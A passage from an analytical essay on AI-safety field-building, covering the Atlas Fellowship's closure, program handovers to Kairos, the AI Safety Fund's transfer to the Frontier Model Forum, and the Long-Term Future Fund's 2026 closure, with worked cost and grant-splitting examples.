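The 2023 announcement did include some results from the first year. Fellows rated their satisfaction and their willingness to recommend Atlas at 9 out of 10, both right after the program and several months later. More than 80 percent answered these anonymous surveys, compared with 52 percent for Arkose's. The median fellow also reported using everyday reasoning techniques, such as noticing their own confusion, about once a week instead of once a month. The announcement estimated that the experience had been fairly transformative for about 30 percent of fellows.

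The repeated survey is useful because it shows that the fellows' enthusiasm outlasted the trip. But they would probably have rated a free stay in California with interesting people highly, whatever it taught them. The evidence that their reasoning habits changed is self-reported, and the program had taught them to value those habits. Atlas also chose students who already did research or had won olympiad medals, so a list of their later achievements would reveal little without a comparison group. Atlas could have compared fellows with finalists who narrowly missed a place.

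Even a good comparison would have taken years. One fellow who defended the scholarships thought nobody could properly judge Atlas for another five to ten years. Vollmer decided to stop about 18 months after launching it, when he could see how many fellows had started serious projects but not what careers they would have.

### Worth the money but not the time

Vollmer's remaining reason was that AI was advancing quickly, and he and other staff expected to have more impact by helping to make it safe. Because of this opportunity cost, a program can be a poor use of its staff's time even if it is worth its funders' money.

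Suppose a program costs $4.5 million a year and does as much good as a funder would gladly pay $7 million for. The funder should support it. But suppose its leading staff could do AI safety work worth $3.5 million more than their salaries:

gain from continuing = $7 million − $4.5 million = $2.5 million

gain from the staff's other work = $3.5 million

The staff would do $1 million more good each year by leaving. The program's budget doesn't include this loss, because salaries reflect what people will accept rather than what they could achieve elsewhere. A grantmaker who compares the program only with other grants could reasonably keep funding it for years. The staff are better placed to notice the problem, though they may overrate a new job because they are tired of the old one.

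Fast progress in AI makes safety work more urgent but makes teaching teenagers a less useful way to support it. Someone who attended Atlas at 16 in the summer of 2023 would typically finish a first degree around 2029. Vollmer didn't make this point about teenagers in his letter, but it matters to anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

The argument has two weak points. First, if an almost equally good candidate would otherwise have taken Vollmer's new job, the safety field gained only the difference between them. Second, the argument shows that particular people should leave, not that the program should end. If somebody with less promising alternatives could have run Atlas nearly as well, the best outcome would have been for Atlas to continue without Vollmer. In his letter, he wrote about considering alternatives carefully but didn't mention looking for a successor.

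### Whether any one reason was enough

Changing one assumption at a time in the example shows how much the reasons depend on each other:

| Change to the example | Gain from continuing | Gain from the staff's other work | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | Leave |
| The program can triple in size with the same leaders | $7.5 million | $3.5 million | Stay |
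| The program does $9 million of good, as its founders hoped | $4.5 million | $3.5 million | Stay |
| The staff's other work is worth less | $2.5 million | $1 million | Stay |

With these numbers, no single reason is enough to justify closing, and removing any one of them reverses the decision. The real figures are unknown, but neither the funding nor the disappointing results look sufficient alone. The program may still have been good, and worth running for 90 students, even if it couldn't grow or fell short of high hopes. Vollmer could also have tried a cheaper version, with smaller scholarships or a less expensive building.

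The limits on Atlas probably made the decision fairly easy once he had somewhere better to go. The prospect of better work could have been enough by itself if he thought AI safety was far more valuable than anything Atlas might do. But then he would have had reason to leave even a growing, successful program, and it would be odd to list the funding first.

### Paying scholarships after the last summer

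Atlas had promised money that its fellows could draw over several years for tuition, equipment, travel or other approved expenses. The charity therefore had to keep operating after its program ended, with somebody to check requests and file tax returns. At the end of 2023, it had nearly $4 million in assets but owed about $3.1 million in scholarships and other grants. In 2024, according to Siviq, it continued paying fellows who asked for their money, and what it owed fell to $1.64 million. That left $538,464 that it hadn't promised to anyone.

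Atlas also had a building to pay for. On 22 November 2023 Vollmer, posting as Jonas V, advertised a Berkeley event venue called Atlantis for rent. This was probably Atlas's own space, since the charity earned $261,418 in rent the following year. It spent $580,245 on premises in the same period, so the building cost it about $319,000, net of rent, after the last students had left. Lightcone, which had a two-month exit from WeWork, had avoided this expense.

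Atlas gave away very little of its spare money in 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it gave $11,375 to FAR AI and $11,200 to GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, and in 2024 it gave $10,000 to a Swiss nonprofit that works on global risks. The rest must eventually go to a charitable purpose, but there seems to be no public record yet of which one.

Vollmer did move into work on AI. By April 2025 he was a venture capitalist at Macroscopic Ventures, according to *Jonas Vollmer*, an index page for the blog Astral Codex Ten. He also raised money for the AI Futures Project, the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario. By September 2025 the project had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors, according to Manifund's *Jonas Vollmer* page. The total is about what Atlas cost in 2023.

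Lin and von Arx were still on the charity's board in 2024, unpaid, with Leopold Aschenbrenner as president. Atlas had 15 employees in 2023 and 4 in 2024. It's unclear where most of the other staff went.

The fellows had a busy chat server, and Vollmer hoped their friendships would last a lifetime. There doesn't seem to be a public account of how active the group has been since. He pointed students who had hoped to apply toward Atlas's reading list and its lists of resources and opportunities.

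The closest alternatives were SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, which von Arx had recommended as somewhat similar in 2022. Both had been running for close to a decade when Atlas closed, and neither depended on it. Students who mainly wanted to meet bright peers and learn about reasoning could apply there instead. No program seems to have replaced Atlas's combination of a summer course and a large scholarship, so students who needed the money probably lost the most.

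## Passing a program to another organization

Nobody took over the Atlas Fellowship when Vollmer left, but several other field-building programs have continued under new managers. In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its funding program for university groups and handed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit about a year old. Kairos had already taken over a research mentorship program and would soon take over a series of student workshops. A research fund partly funded by AI companies also got a new manager in 2025, but only because its previous manager had run out of money.

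### Why Open Philanthropy gave up the small grants

A university AI safety group is a student club that runs courses and talks. It spends most of its money on food, rooms and retreats. Open Philanthropy began funding these groups in 2022, when the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) stopped paying organizers at selected universities. CEA sent organizers who still wanted funding to a new Open Philanthropy fellowship, which also covered effective altruism groups.

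Two and a half years later, Open Philanthropy started to undo this. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Eli Rose (2024) announced that effective altruism groups would have to apply to CEA for funding again from January 2025. Student groups take a lot of attention for the money involved, and Open Philanthropy had many larger things to fund. CEA already mentored organizers and held retreats for them, so it knew things about them that a grantmaker wouldn't learn from an application. Rose thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the program but could not be an excellent one.

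In a hypothetical case, a grantmaker that assesses 100 groups for four hours each per year would spend 400 hours on grants of perhaps a few thousand dollars apiece. One large grant to an intermediary might take 40 hours. The intermediary would then have to do the 400 hours of work, but it could use the same conversations to advise the groups.

The same reasoning applied to AI safety groups, but Open Philanthropy kept those for the time being because it saw no clear candidate to take them. Kairos had announced itself only six weeks before Rose's post. By 22 July 2025, Kairos had spent most of a year mentoring group organizers, and Open Philanthropy cited Kairos's strong team and mentoring record. Open Philanthropy also said that organizers had needed more active support than it had given them, and that it valued the groups as much as ever. Its later grants support that last statement, though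 funders often say something like it when they leave an area.

Open Philanthropy handed over only part of the program. Coefficient Giving still invites organizations with full-time staff to apply directly if they run programs for students, according to *University Group Funding*, the page that replaced the old application form. Open Philanthropy also continued to fund most of what it handed over, through its grants to Kairos.

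### What changed for student groups

Kairos merged the grants with its own mentorship program for organizers and named the combined program the Pathfinder Fellowship. A new group first gets $500. The organizer then drafts a budget with a mentor's help, and Kairos funds the group based on that budget. Kairos said the bar for acceptance and the funding amounts would stay about the same.

Open Philanthropy used to pay funding into organizers' own bank accounts, which could complicate a student's taxes. Under Pathfinder, groups without a legal entity now get fiscal sponsorship from BERI, the charity that used to sponsor MATS, and organizers pay with a card that has a spending limit. This is probably the clearest improvement for students who only need to cover small expenses, such as food for a reading group.

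Some groups had a harder time getting money. The first Pathfinder deadline was 6 August, 15 days after the announcement and in the middle of most students' summer vacation. Kairos's *Pathfinder Support Grants* describes a faster route with no deadline and an answer within a month, but that route is mainly for people who have been through Pathfinder or its predecessor. An organizer whom Open Philanthropy had funded for years would probably have had to accept a mentor to get the money if they had never joined the mentorship program.

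Undergraduate organizers had also lost their pay, though not because of the handover. Open Philanthropy had offered them stipends of roughly $21 to $27 an hour in the United States, but stopped taking new applications at the end of 2024. Its survey of organizers found that stipends increased their motivation, their hours and, by their own account, their effectiveness. Some couldn't have organized without one. But organizers also reported that other students tended to view the payments somewhat negatively. Rose called the decision difficult and thought that students who already had to explain unusual ideas shouldn't have to defend their wages too. A month later, Open Philanthropy restored stipends for graduate students, which it had cut by mistake, and Pathfinder offers them to some.

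Habryka objected that a funder wastes money if it makes less cost-effective grants to look frugal. Organizers would also find it awkward to explain that their club believed in cost-effectiveness but made an exception for appearances. Another commenter replied that Open Philanthropy had never shown the stipends to be cost-effective. Paid organizers may work more than volunteers, but not enough to justify the cost, and a club that asks people to be altruistic may recruit better if nobody is paid to run it. The reply seems right about the evidence, since organizers were rating their own effectiveness and Rose's post doesn't compare the gain with the cost of the stipends. A third commenter suggested keeping stipends for students with financial need, which would have addressed the worst effect of the cut at a fraction of the cost.

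### Growth since the handover

Before the handover, Kairos said the network it supported had about 50 university AI safety groups. In autumn 2025, it reported nearly 100 groups and more than $1.4 million in grants. Its homepage listed 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries for that semester, so the other groups presumably got support another way or in an earlier round.

About a year later, Kairos's *Head of Groups* (2026), a job advertisement, still gave the number as nearly 100, but with $9.5 million to spend on them over the next two years:

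grants so far, per group = $1.4 million ÷ 100 = $14,000

planned spending, per group per year = $9.5 million ÷ 2 ÷ 100 = $47,500

So either each group will soon have much more money or Kairos expects to have many more groups. Kairos is also considering full-time regional organizers, which would use some of the money.

The $9.5 million is presumably part of the two-year, $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving that Kairos announced around September 2026. Open Philanthropy's earlier grants were far smaller. Good Ventures records one of $886,285 for Kairos's work with AI safety groups and another of $195,000 for general support.

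Kairos also looked for signs that its programs had changed people's careers. It had an AI agent search for what past participants were doing and checked the results by hand. Of the more than 1,200 people its programs had trained by then, it found about 80, or roughly one in 15, who had gone on to full-time jobs at organizations it considered central to AI safety. Kairos thinks it deserves most of the credit for a large fraction of these moves, partly because many of the 80 had been in no other AI safety program. Some would probably have taken such jobs anyway, and Kairos does not seem to have compared participants with applicants it turned down.

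None of this isolates the effect of the handover. Applications to Kairos's mentorship program rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months of 2026, and applicants often cited recent AI news as their reason for applying. Student groups would likely have grown under Open Philanthropy too, but Open Philanthropy would have struggled to provide a mentor for each new organizer.

### Where SPAR and the workshops came from

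The mentorship program is the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), in which people work part-time and online with an experienced researcher for three months. It began as a student project. BASIS's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR)* describes the first round in spring 2023, when the AI safety group at Berkeley matched 38 participants with 12 researchers. Groups at Stanford and Georgia Tech began helping to organize it, and by summer 2024 SPAR had its own small team outside the universities.

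In *Introducing Kairos*, Agustín Covarrubias and Neav Topaz (2024) announced that their new organization would run SPAR and the Fieldbuilder Support Program, a mentorship program for group organizers that had just left CEA and later became Pathfinder. Neither CEA nor SPAR's earlier team seems to have published its reasons for handing over its program. Students started SPAR's team and may have handed the program over because they were graduating, but that is a guess. It is also unclear which staff moved with the programs. Kairos lists CEA among its staff's former employers, so at least one person probably moved with the Fieldbuilder Support Program.

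SPAR grew quickly after Kairos adopted it. More than 160 people took part in the spring 2025 round, the first under Kairos, and 309 in the autumn. Kairos expected to accept well over 500 in its latest round in 2026. It describes this as a fivefold increase since it adopted the program. Kairos must be counting from a round before its own first one, because growth from 160 to 500 is only about threefold.

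The Global Challenges Project ran three-day workshops that introduced students to AI safety and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had supported the project since at least March 2023, and its *Global Challenges Project General Support 2024* records a further $441,000. The project planned six workshops for 2025, in Boston, Oxford and Berkeley. Toward the end of that year its leaders took other jobs, and Kairos stepped in so that the workshops could continue.

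Something similar could have happened at Atlas, where the leaders also had somewhere else to go. Kairos took on the project, but the project's leaders didn't come with it, so Kairos had to advertise for a director to give the introductory talks and run the events. The workshops stopped in the meantime, and Kairos expected the next one in March or April 2026. It's unclear whether the last workshop on the 2025 schedule, in Oxford in December, went ahead.

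Kairos now seems very pleased with the workshops it took over. At the time, it said only that it believed their effect on participants was within a factor of ten of SPAR's, at a similar cost per person, so they could have been much more or much less cost-effective than SPAR. By September 2026, it considered short workshops the best way it knew to get people who already understood AI safety to start working on it full-time, and it was hiring a team to run more of them.

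### The AI Safety Fund's forced move

Unlike Kairos's predecessors, the Meridian Institute could not choose when to hand over its work. It was a nonprofit consultancy, founded in 1997, that worked mainly on subjects such as climate and food. Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was in a financial crisis and "out of runway". It would lay off most of its staff, transfer what work it could, and finish by the end of September. It apparently finished sooner, since Meridian Institute's *About Meridian* dates the closure to July.

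Meridian managed the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million for outside research on the safety of advanced models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, set up the fund in October 2023 with several philanthropic funders, including Jaan Tallinn. When the fund began, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* said that Meridian would run it with advice from a committee of independent experts, people from AI companies, and people with grantmaking experience.

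The Forum took over the fund itself. The money was evidently still available after Meridian's crisis, because Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) reports that the Forum awarded more than $5 million to 11 organizations that December. The fund had asked for proposals in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year for results, and the fund changed managers during that time.

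The move made the fund less independent. A major purpose of the fund is to pay outsiders to test AI models, and an association of the companies that build many of those models now decides who gets the money. An earlier version of the Forum's page described the fund as independently administered, but the current version, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, omits that description and doesn't mention the advisory committee. The fund's notice about the transfer presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. The connection does help researchers who need access to a model or want to know which problems the companies are stuck on, but it's a disadvantage for anyone who proposes to show that a member company's safeguards don't work.

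Meridian's independence also had limits. Its committee included people from AI companies, and a manager that wants to keep its contract has reason not to annoy the companies that pay for the fund. Still, Meridian could have approved an embarrassing project without its own members complaining.

The December grants are somewhat reassuring. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming against their users, and FAR AI received money to study the gap between models' safeguards and the people attacking them. But these topics came from calls for proposals issued under Meridian, and outsiders don't know which of the more than 100 proposals the Forum turned down. How the Forum spends the remaining money, probably less than half of the original pool, will be a better test. It plans to fund narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to research. The Forum could make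 the fund much more credible by naming the people who choose the projects and keeping company staff out of decisions about their own models.

### What a handover needs

| Program | Old manager | New manager | Why it changed hands | Name afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentorship for group organizers | CEA | Kairos, 2024 | No public reason | Changed in 2025 |
| SPAR | A small independent team | Kairos, 2024 | No public reason | Kept |
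| Funding for AI safety groups | Open Philanthropy | Kairos, 2025 | Groups needed more support | Changed |
| Global Challenges Project | Its own leaders | Kairos, 2025 | Leaders took other jobs | Kept |
| AI Safety Fund | Meridian Institute | Frontier Model Forum, 2025 | Manager ran out of money | Kept |

A willing recipient seems to be the hardest thing to find. Open Philanthropy could wait for one because it had plenty of money and nobody was forcing it to stop. A program with weeks of cash left has to take whoever is available or go without one, as AISS mostly did. Meridian's funders at least had an organization that already knew the fund. Finding another independent manager within a few months would have been difficult, though perhaps not impossible.

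The recipient also needs money. Open Philanthropy funded the replacement when it closed its own program, so the new organization didn't have to raise money for the groups from scratch. An independent program that is closing because funders turned it down can't offer that funding. Arkose could have given its methods and database to a new owner, but the new owner would have had to ask the same funders for money.

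The new organization needs to learn how the work is done, either from a person who moves with the program or from notes good enough for a stranger to use. Kairos keeps a resource center with dozens of articles for university group organizers, so a new mentor doesn't have to invent the advice. A workshop is harder to document because much of it depends on how the presenter handles sharp questions from students. That may be part of why the Global Challenges Project had to pause when its leaders left, whereas SPAR began a new round less than four months after Kairos announced it was taking over.

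Transferring users' data is a separate problem because users gave it to the original organization, not its successor. A student's application to a funder, for example, may include details of their finances or doubts about a co-organizer. It's unclear whether Open Philanthropy passed any files to Kairos. Groups had to apply again anyway, which took time but let them choose what to share with Kairos.

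Kairos is now building a more general solution called Talent Commons, a shared database of people who have taken part in field-building programs or applied for jobs. People must consent to being in it, can read everything on their own profile and can leave at any time. If a program closed, other organizations could still use its participants' records. This openness probably has a drawback, because mentors may leave out their doubts if they know the student will read their comments. But it seems better than sharing private notes about people who don't know the notes exist.

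Finally, the two sides have to decide whether the program keeps its name. Keeping it helps people find a program they have heard of, which is presumably why SPAR and the Global Challenges Project kept theirs. A new name made sense for Pathfinder, which combined two programs. But an old name also carries a reputation earned under the previous manager, which the new one may not deserve. The LTFF refused to pass on its name when it closed in 2026. The AI Safety Fund kept its name, so a researcher who remembers it from 2024 could easily assume that an independent body still runs it.

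### Depending on Kairos

Kairos says in a job advertisement that it provides most of the support university AI safety groups receive. It also runs the workshops and SPAR, which it describes as the largest research fellowship in the field. Each handover made Kairos a more natural choice for the next one, because it had the staff, the funder's trust and a record of taking over programs.

The danger is that one failure would now affect all of these at once. Suppose that any organization supporting student groups has a 10 percent chance of collapsing within two years. If one organization supports 100 groups, there is a 10 percent chance that they all lose their support together. If four organizations support 25 groups each, and their fortunes are unconnected, then:

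chance that all four collapse = 0.1⁴ = 0.01%

chance that at least one collapses = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

On average, ten groups lose their support in either case. With four organizations, a failure is more likely, but at least one organization almost always survives and could take on the groups that lost support.

In AI safety, though, Coefficient Giving would probably fund all four such organizations, so a change in its strategy could close them all in the same year. Finding a second funder for student groups would therefore protect them more than splitting up Kairos would. Open Philanthropy was already the main funder of many of these groups before the handover, so the handover hardly increased the concentration of funding.

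Kairos's influence over each group did increase. Organizers could previously get money from one organization and advice from another, and could ignore the advice. Now the mentor who helps draft the budget works for the organization that approves it. Kairos partly offsets this by funding experienced organizers without giving them a mentor.

Kairos's size may also become a problem. It had three employees in January 2026 and 12 by about September, and planned to have 18 by the end of the year. It was starting an incubator, a team for short-term projects and the database, while expanding everything else. Commenters on its announcement warned that it might be taking on too much and might have to fire people later. Its two years of funding will last much longer than what AISS or Arkose had. But AI Safety Camp survived its crisis because two organizers could run it unpaid, and an organization with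 18 employees can't shrink like that without dropping programs.

One reader asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. A university group organizer replied that far fewer people work on safety than on making AI more capable. If there were 900 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, training ten more of each would increase the first group by about 1 percent and the second by 10 percent, which the organizer would consider a good trade. The reader wasn't persuaded, because companies may need both kinds of researcher to make progress. If they need one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and are short of safety researchers, then ten more would let them put another 90 capabilities researchers to work.

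Which of them is right depends on whether a shortage of safety researchers slows the companies down, and neither offered evidence on that. People disagreed about the Lightcone Offices for much the same reason. When many groups had separate advisers, they could reach different conclusions about whether their members should work at AI companies. The organizer who defended Kairos had run an independent advising program for university groups before Kairos existed, and thought Kairos was helping students think carefully about that question. If so, the groups are well advised, but most of them would now have the same blind spots.

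## Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a successor ready in August 2026, but they closed the fund and made the successor start under a new name. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, handed its student groups to Kairos and continued to pay for them. The LTFF managers' reasons concerned how they wanted to spend their time more than whether anyone still needed small grants.

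### What the fund paid for

The LTFF made more than 820 grants from 2017 onward, worth just under $35 million in total, according to EA Funds:

average grant = $35 million ÷ 820 ≈ $43,000

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grew quickly after 2020. In its November 2020 round, it supported ten projects with up to $355,000. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, listed $982,469 for 18 grantees and a $675,000 donation from Jaan Tallinn. By the end of 2021, the fund expected to rely mainly on larger funders because small donors could no longer cover its grants. EA Funds' *December 2021* listed $50,000 for John Wentworth's AI alignment research among the grants the fund's managers were most excited about.

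Many grants paid for one person to work full-time for a while. The managers often offered new grantees about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry. Someone who could earn $120,000 would get $84,000 a year, and at that rate an average grant would last about six months. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead. Another reader answered that professors accept lower salaries partly for prestige and tenure, which the LTFF couldn't offer.

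### Parikh's reasons

Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, explained the decision in EA Funds' closing post, but said the other managers might not agree with all of his explanation. He first cited the growth of other funders. Several now make many grants for technical research, career changes, policy and field-building, which hardly anyone did in 2017.

The managers also had other work they considered more valuable. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together. Some managers planned to keep making grants part-time there and at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), which Parikh also runs.

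Third, Parikh doubted that hiring more people to read applications was the best way to help donors, who may soon have billions of dollars to give away. The field needs people with the judgment to notice important things that others have missed and then act on them. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organizations or doing technical work, and few understand a subject deeply without years of experience in it. They also have to look for facts that might change their minds, whereas researchers encounter such facts when their experiments fail. The LTFF had therefore relied on managers who spent most of their time on the kinds of work they funded.

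That explains why Parikh didn't want to run a full-time fund, but not why a part-time one had to close. The reason was probably slow grantmaking. Parikh conceded that small grants at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which houses EA Funds, benefit greatly from dedicated staff. The LTFF's busy part-time managers had caused much of the delay that hurt its applicants in 2023.

Finally, some of the grants that Parikh liked best were awkward for CEA. They went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy, and their legal and reputational risks meant they took a disproportionate amount of time, so Parikh had started to consider fewer of them. Parikh thought CEA's caution was reasonable but didn't want to work under it, and saw this as a personal preference that wouldn't carry over to the new fund.

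I find this last part hard to accept, because the new fund also belongs to CEA and faces the same laws. EA Funds says unusual grants remain within the new fund's scope and that it is working on better procedures for them. Until those procedures work, the new managers will have to spend the extra time or turn down some of these applicants.

### Whether others had filled the niche

Closing the LTFF would do its applicants little harm if other funders already served them, but they would still need someone to replace the managers if the managers merely preferred other work.

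The closing post mostly supports the view that the managers no longer wanted the job. Only its point about other funders concerns the need for the LTFF, and Parikh doesn't show that those funders make grants of the same size to the same people. Parikh also wanted to preserve a well-known place where people with promising early projects could apply at any time without an introduction, which would be unnecessary if they had plenty of other places like it.

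EA Funds opened a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on the same day, 11 August, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Its head, Lowe Lundin, wrote that the niche needs many more funders. He was asking for donations at the time, which gave him a reason to say so, but the LTFF's managers backed the same view with a quarter of their remaining money. The growth of other funders made the managers' departure less harmful than it would have been in 2017, but it didn't make the LTFF redundant.

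### Why the new fund couldn't keep the name

Parikh thought the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people. An entirely different team using the same name would inherit a reputation, good or bad, that it hadn't earned. A new name encourages donors and applicants to judge Lundin by his own grants.

The LTFF had changed managers before without changing its name. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund in 2021, stepped down in 2023. Habryka was there in 2021 and still there in 2026, so newer managers could learn from someone who remembered earlier decisions. But in August 2026 the whole team left at once, with only Parikh staying on as an adviser.

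The scope changed too. The LTFF could fund anything meant to improve the long-term future, although in recent years it had mostly funded work on AI. The new fund supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI.

The name change seems to be having its intended effect on at least one adviser to donors, Giving What We Can. Its *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists the new fund as a supported program but doesn't recommend it, because Giving What We Can hasn't evaluated it yet.

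### Dividing the last $3.7 million

The managers thought that donors had trusted them personally to choose the grants. Giving everything to Lundin's team would have broken that trust, while spending it all quickly themselves might have meant accepting weaker projects. They decided on a split:

- About $2.8 million would go to existing LTFF applicants and other longtermist projects, meaning projects that aim to improve the long-term future. The LTFF's managers would make the final decisions.
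- About $0.9 million would go to the Transformative AI Fund, so that it could make grants before it had raised any money of its own.

At the LTFF's average grant size, $2.8 million would pay for about 65 grants. The managers planned to make some grants through the fund's normal process and most of the rest through Lightcone Commons. In July, Lightcone Commons expected about $2 million from the LTFF in its first round, which would leave roughly $800,000 for the normal process.

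The LTFF continued to consider live applications and promised every applicant an answer. If applicants had agreed to let other funders see their applications, the LTFF also sent these to Lightcone Commons, which emailed the applicants instructions for editing the imported version. With permission, the LTFF might also pass promising applications to Lundin, even after turning them down, and would tell the applicant when it did. This was better treatment than AISS got in 2023, when Hepburn had to find out from elsewhere why the fund hadn't answered.

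The transfer made applications less private. By default, funders, evaluators and people with budgets for quick grants can see an application, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply* page. Someone who ticked a box for "other funders" may have expected three or four grantmakers to see their application. Habryka talks to each new funder first, partly to check that they will treat applications as sensitive.

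### How the S-Process splits a bill

Lightcone Commons uses the S-Process, the method behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant rounds. According to SFF, the name is short for "Simulation Process" because participants can simulate what would happen if funders trusted different evaluators.

As in SFF's rounds, evaluators judge how much good another dollar would do at each project, and funders decide which evaluators to follow. Funders can also rank projects themselves. When two funders want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in the round.

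Suppose one funder is giving away $6 million and another $2 million, and both want to give a project $400,000:

larger funder pays = $400,000 × 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = $300,000

smaller funder pays = $400,000 × 2 ÷ (6 + 2) = $100,000

If the smaller funder would go up to $500,000 but the larger one would stop at $400,000, the smaller one pays the last $100,000 alone. If a third funder with $2 million joins and also wants to give the project $400,000, they split that sum into $240,000, $80,000 and $80,000 without having to renegotiate.

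The rule addresses a common problem among donors, who would each like somebody else to pay for the popular projects first so that they have more money left for the things only they care about. The smaller funder in the example could still cheat by pretending not to want the project, and the larger one would then pay the whole $400,000. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, was an evaluator in the first round and in four SFF rounds. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he agrees that people can game the system somewhat but thinks the others would notice.

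The rule suits the LTFF's preference for unusual projects. The funders on the July list expected to give about $24 million in total. If all of them wanted to fund the same $50,000 project, the LTFF would pay only about $4,200, but it would pay the full $50,000 if no other funder wanted the project. So much of the LTFF's last money could go to projects the other funders would have passed over, if its managers found enough of them.

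### Managers on both sides of the transaction

Habryka managed the LTFF, runs the company behind Lightcone Commons and evaluates grants on it. Parikh led the LTFF, was also an evaluator, and runs the ARM Fund, which expected to put another $2 million into the round. Both helped decide that the LTFF's money should go through the platform, and then helped choose who received it.

Lightcone normally charges funders 3 percent for the platform and 2 percent for the evaluators, on top of the grants. It waived both fees for the LTFF, which saves $100,000 on $2 million in grants. A reader of the closing post welcomed the waiver but thought it didn't address the bigger conflict of interest. In such a small field, many grant recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money. The reader considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone acknowledged it.

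EA Funds' main defense is that LTFF donors chose these managers, so letting them take part in the round respects the donors' wishes. That is a good reason for the managers to allocate the money, but it doesn't show that they needed Habryka's platform to do it. A new platform benefits from a large first round even if it earns no fee on some of the money. Tallinn had promised $10 million if other funders matched it, and the LTFF's $2 million counted toward the match. The other funders on the list would have reached the target anyway, so the benefit to Lightcone was probably modest.

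The reader's worry about friends is harder to dismiss. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund gave individuals budgets to distribute as grants. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) repeated secondhand stories about groups of friends performing for the people with budgets, and about one grantor who favored people they found attractive. Young's remedies include prediction markets on whether a Lightcone evaluator will fail to declare an important conflict of interest, and money for investigative journalists to examine large funders, including Lightcone Commons.

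A simpler step would be to publish each grant that used LTFF money and disclose any personal or professional ties between the grantee and the evaluators who recommended it. Evaluators on the platform may use pseudonyms and choose who reads their assessments. Funders can consider this when they decide whom to trust, but people who donated to the LTFF years ago can't.

### What small applicants get instead

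By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants and published a report on the round, in which it had expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The amount given as small grants matters more to a former LTFF applicant than the total, since 20 grants of $1 million would use up most of the money.

The Transformative AI Fund started with much less money. Its seed grant would pay for about 21 grants of the LTFF's average size, or about three months of grantmaking at the LTFF's pace of roughly 90 grants a year. Lundin was asking donors for several times more. He promised quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026, and asked people to judge the fund by those rather than by its launch post.

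| | LTFF | Transformative AI Fund | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Mostly part-time managers | A full-time team | Each funder, often following evaluators |
| Usual grant | About $43,000 on average | $10,000 to $150,000 | No set size |
| Time to an answer | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 | No figure promised yet | Two to five months at launch, with some quick grants |

Lundin won't publish a target for response times until his team can meet it. That's sensible, given that the LTFF promised to respond within eight weeks and didn't, but applicants who are short of money still can't plan without knowing when they'll hear back.

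A commenter on Habryka's announcement calculated that quarterly rounds with a two-month evaluation would leave people waiting two to five months. Habryka replied that after the first round the average would be closer to two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, with answers in two to three weeks. But under the schedule he announced, someone who applied the day after the August deadline would hear in late January, five months later. For a director with six months of cash who needs two months to close properly:

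latest time to apply = 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 month from now

She would already be a month too late, unless she got a quick grant. Funders can give people they choose a budget to spend immediately on these grants. If one of these people gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the project is awarded in the next round goes back into that person's budget. Habryka wants most successful applicants to eventually receive some money this way within two weeks, but expected few quick grants in the first round.

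Small projects may also struggle to get anyone's attention. Mowshowitz reports that SFF's 2026 evaluators had more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on them, or nine minutes per application. He thought the process was clearly breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their interests, which should improve their assessments of the rest. But unlike SFF, it doesn't assign every application to at least one evaluator, so an unknown student's application might get only a few stars from the screening staff.

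The pay also favors large grants. An evaluator who directs $1 million earns $20,000 whether the money goes to one organization or to 25 individuals, even though assessing 25 individuals takes far more work. Habryka believes that many of the most effective grants are small, and evaluators who agree can make such grants, but they would do the additional work without extra pay.

Other applicants clearly gain, because one short application now reaches many funders, who can support companies and political advocacy without involving CEA. Lightcone Commons provides fiscal sponsorship for individuals whose work counts as charitable. Someone with an unusual project that an evaluator already understands is probably better off than under the LTFF. An unknown newcomer depends mostly on Lundin's team, and will be worse off if the team can't raise much money. People working on biological risks that don't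 involve AI have lost a fund that could support them.

### Whether new money will reach small projects

Donors from AI companies could give far more than all of this. Lundin cites an essay on American philanthropy by Nan Ransohoff, who estimates that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in intended giving. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar projection of about $40 billion a year by Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving. Berger's figure covers all of American philanthropy and assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic had done so by late November, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026).

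Suppose only a thousandth of Berger's $40 billion went to projects like those the LTFF supported. That would be $40 million a year, more than the LTFF gave away in nine years. But somebody would have to choose the projects:

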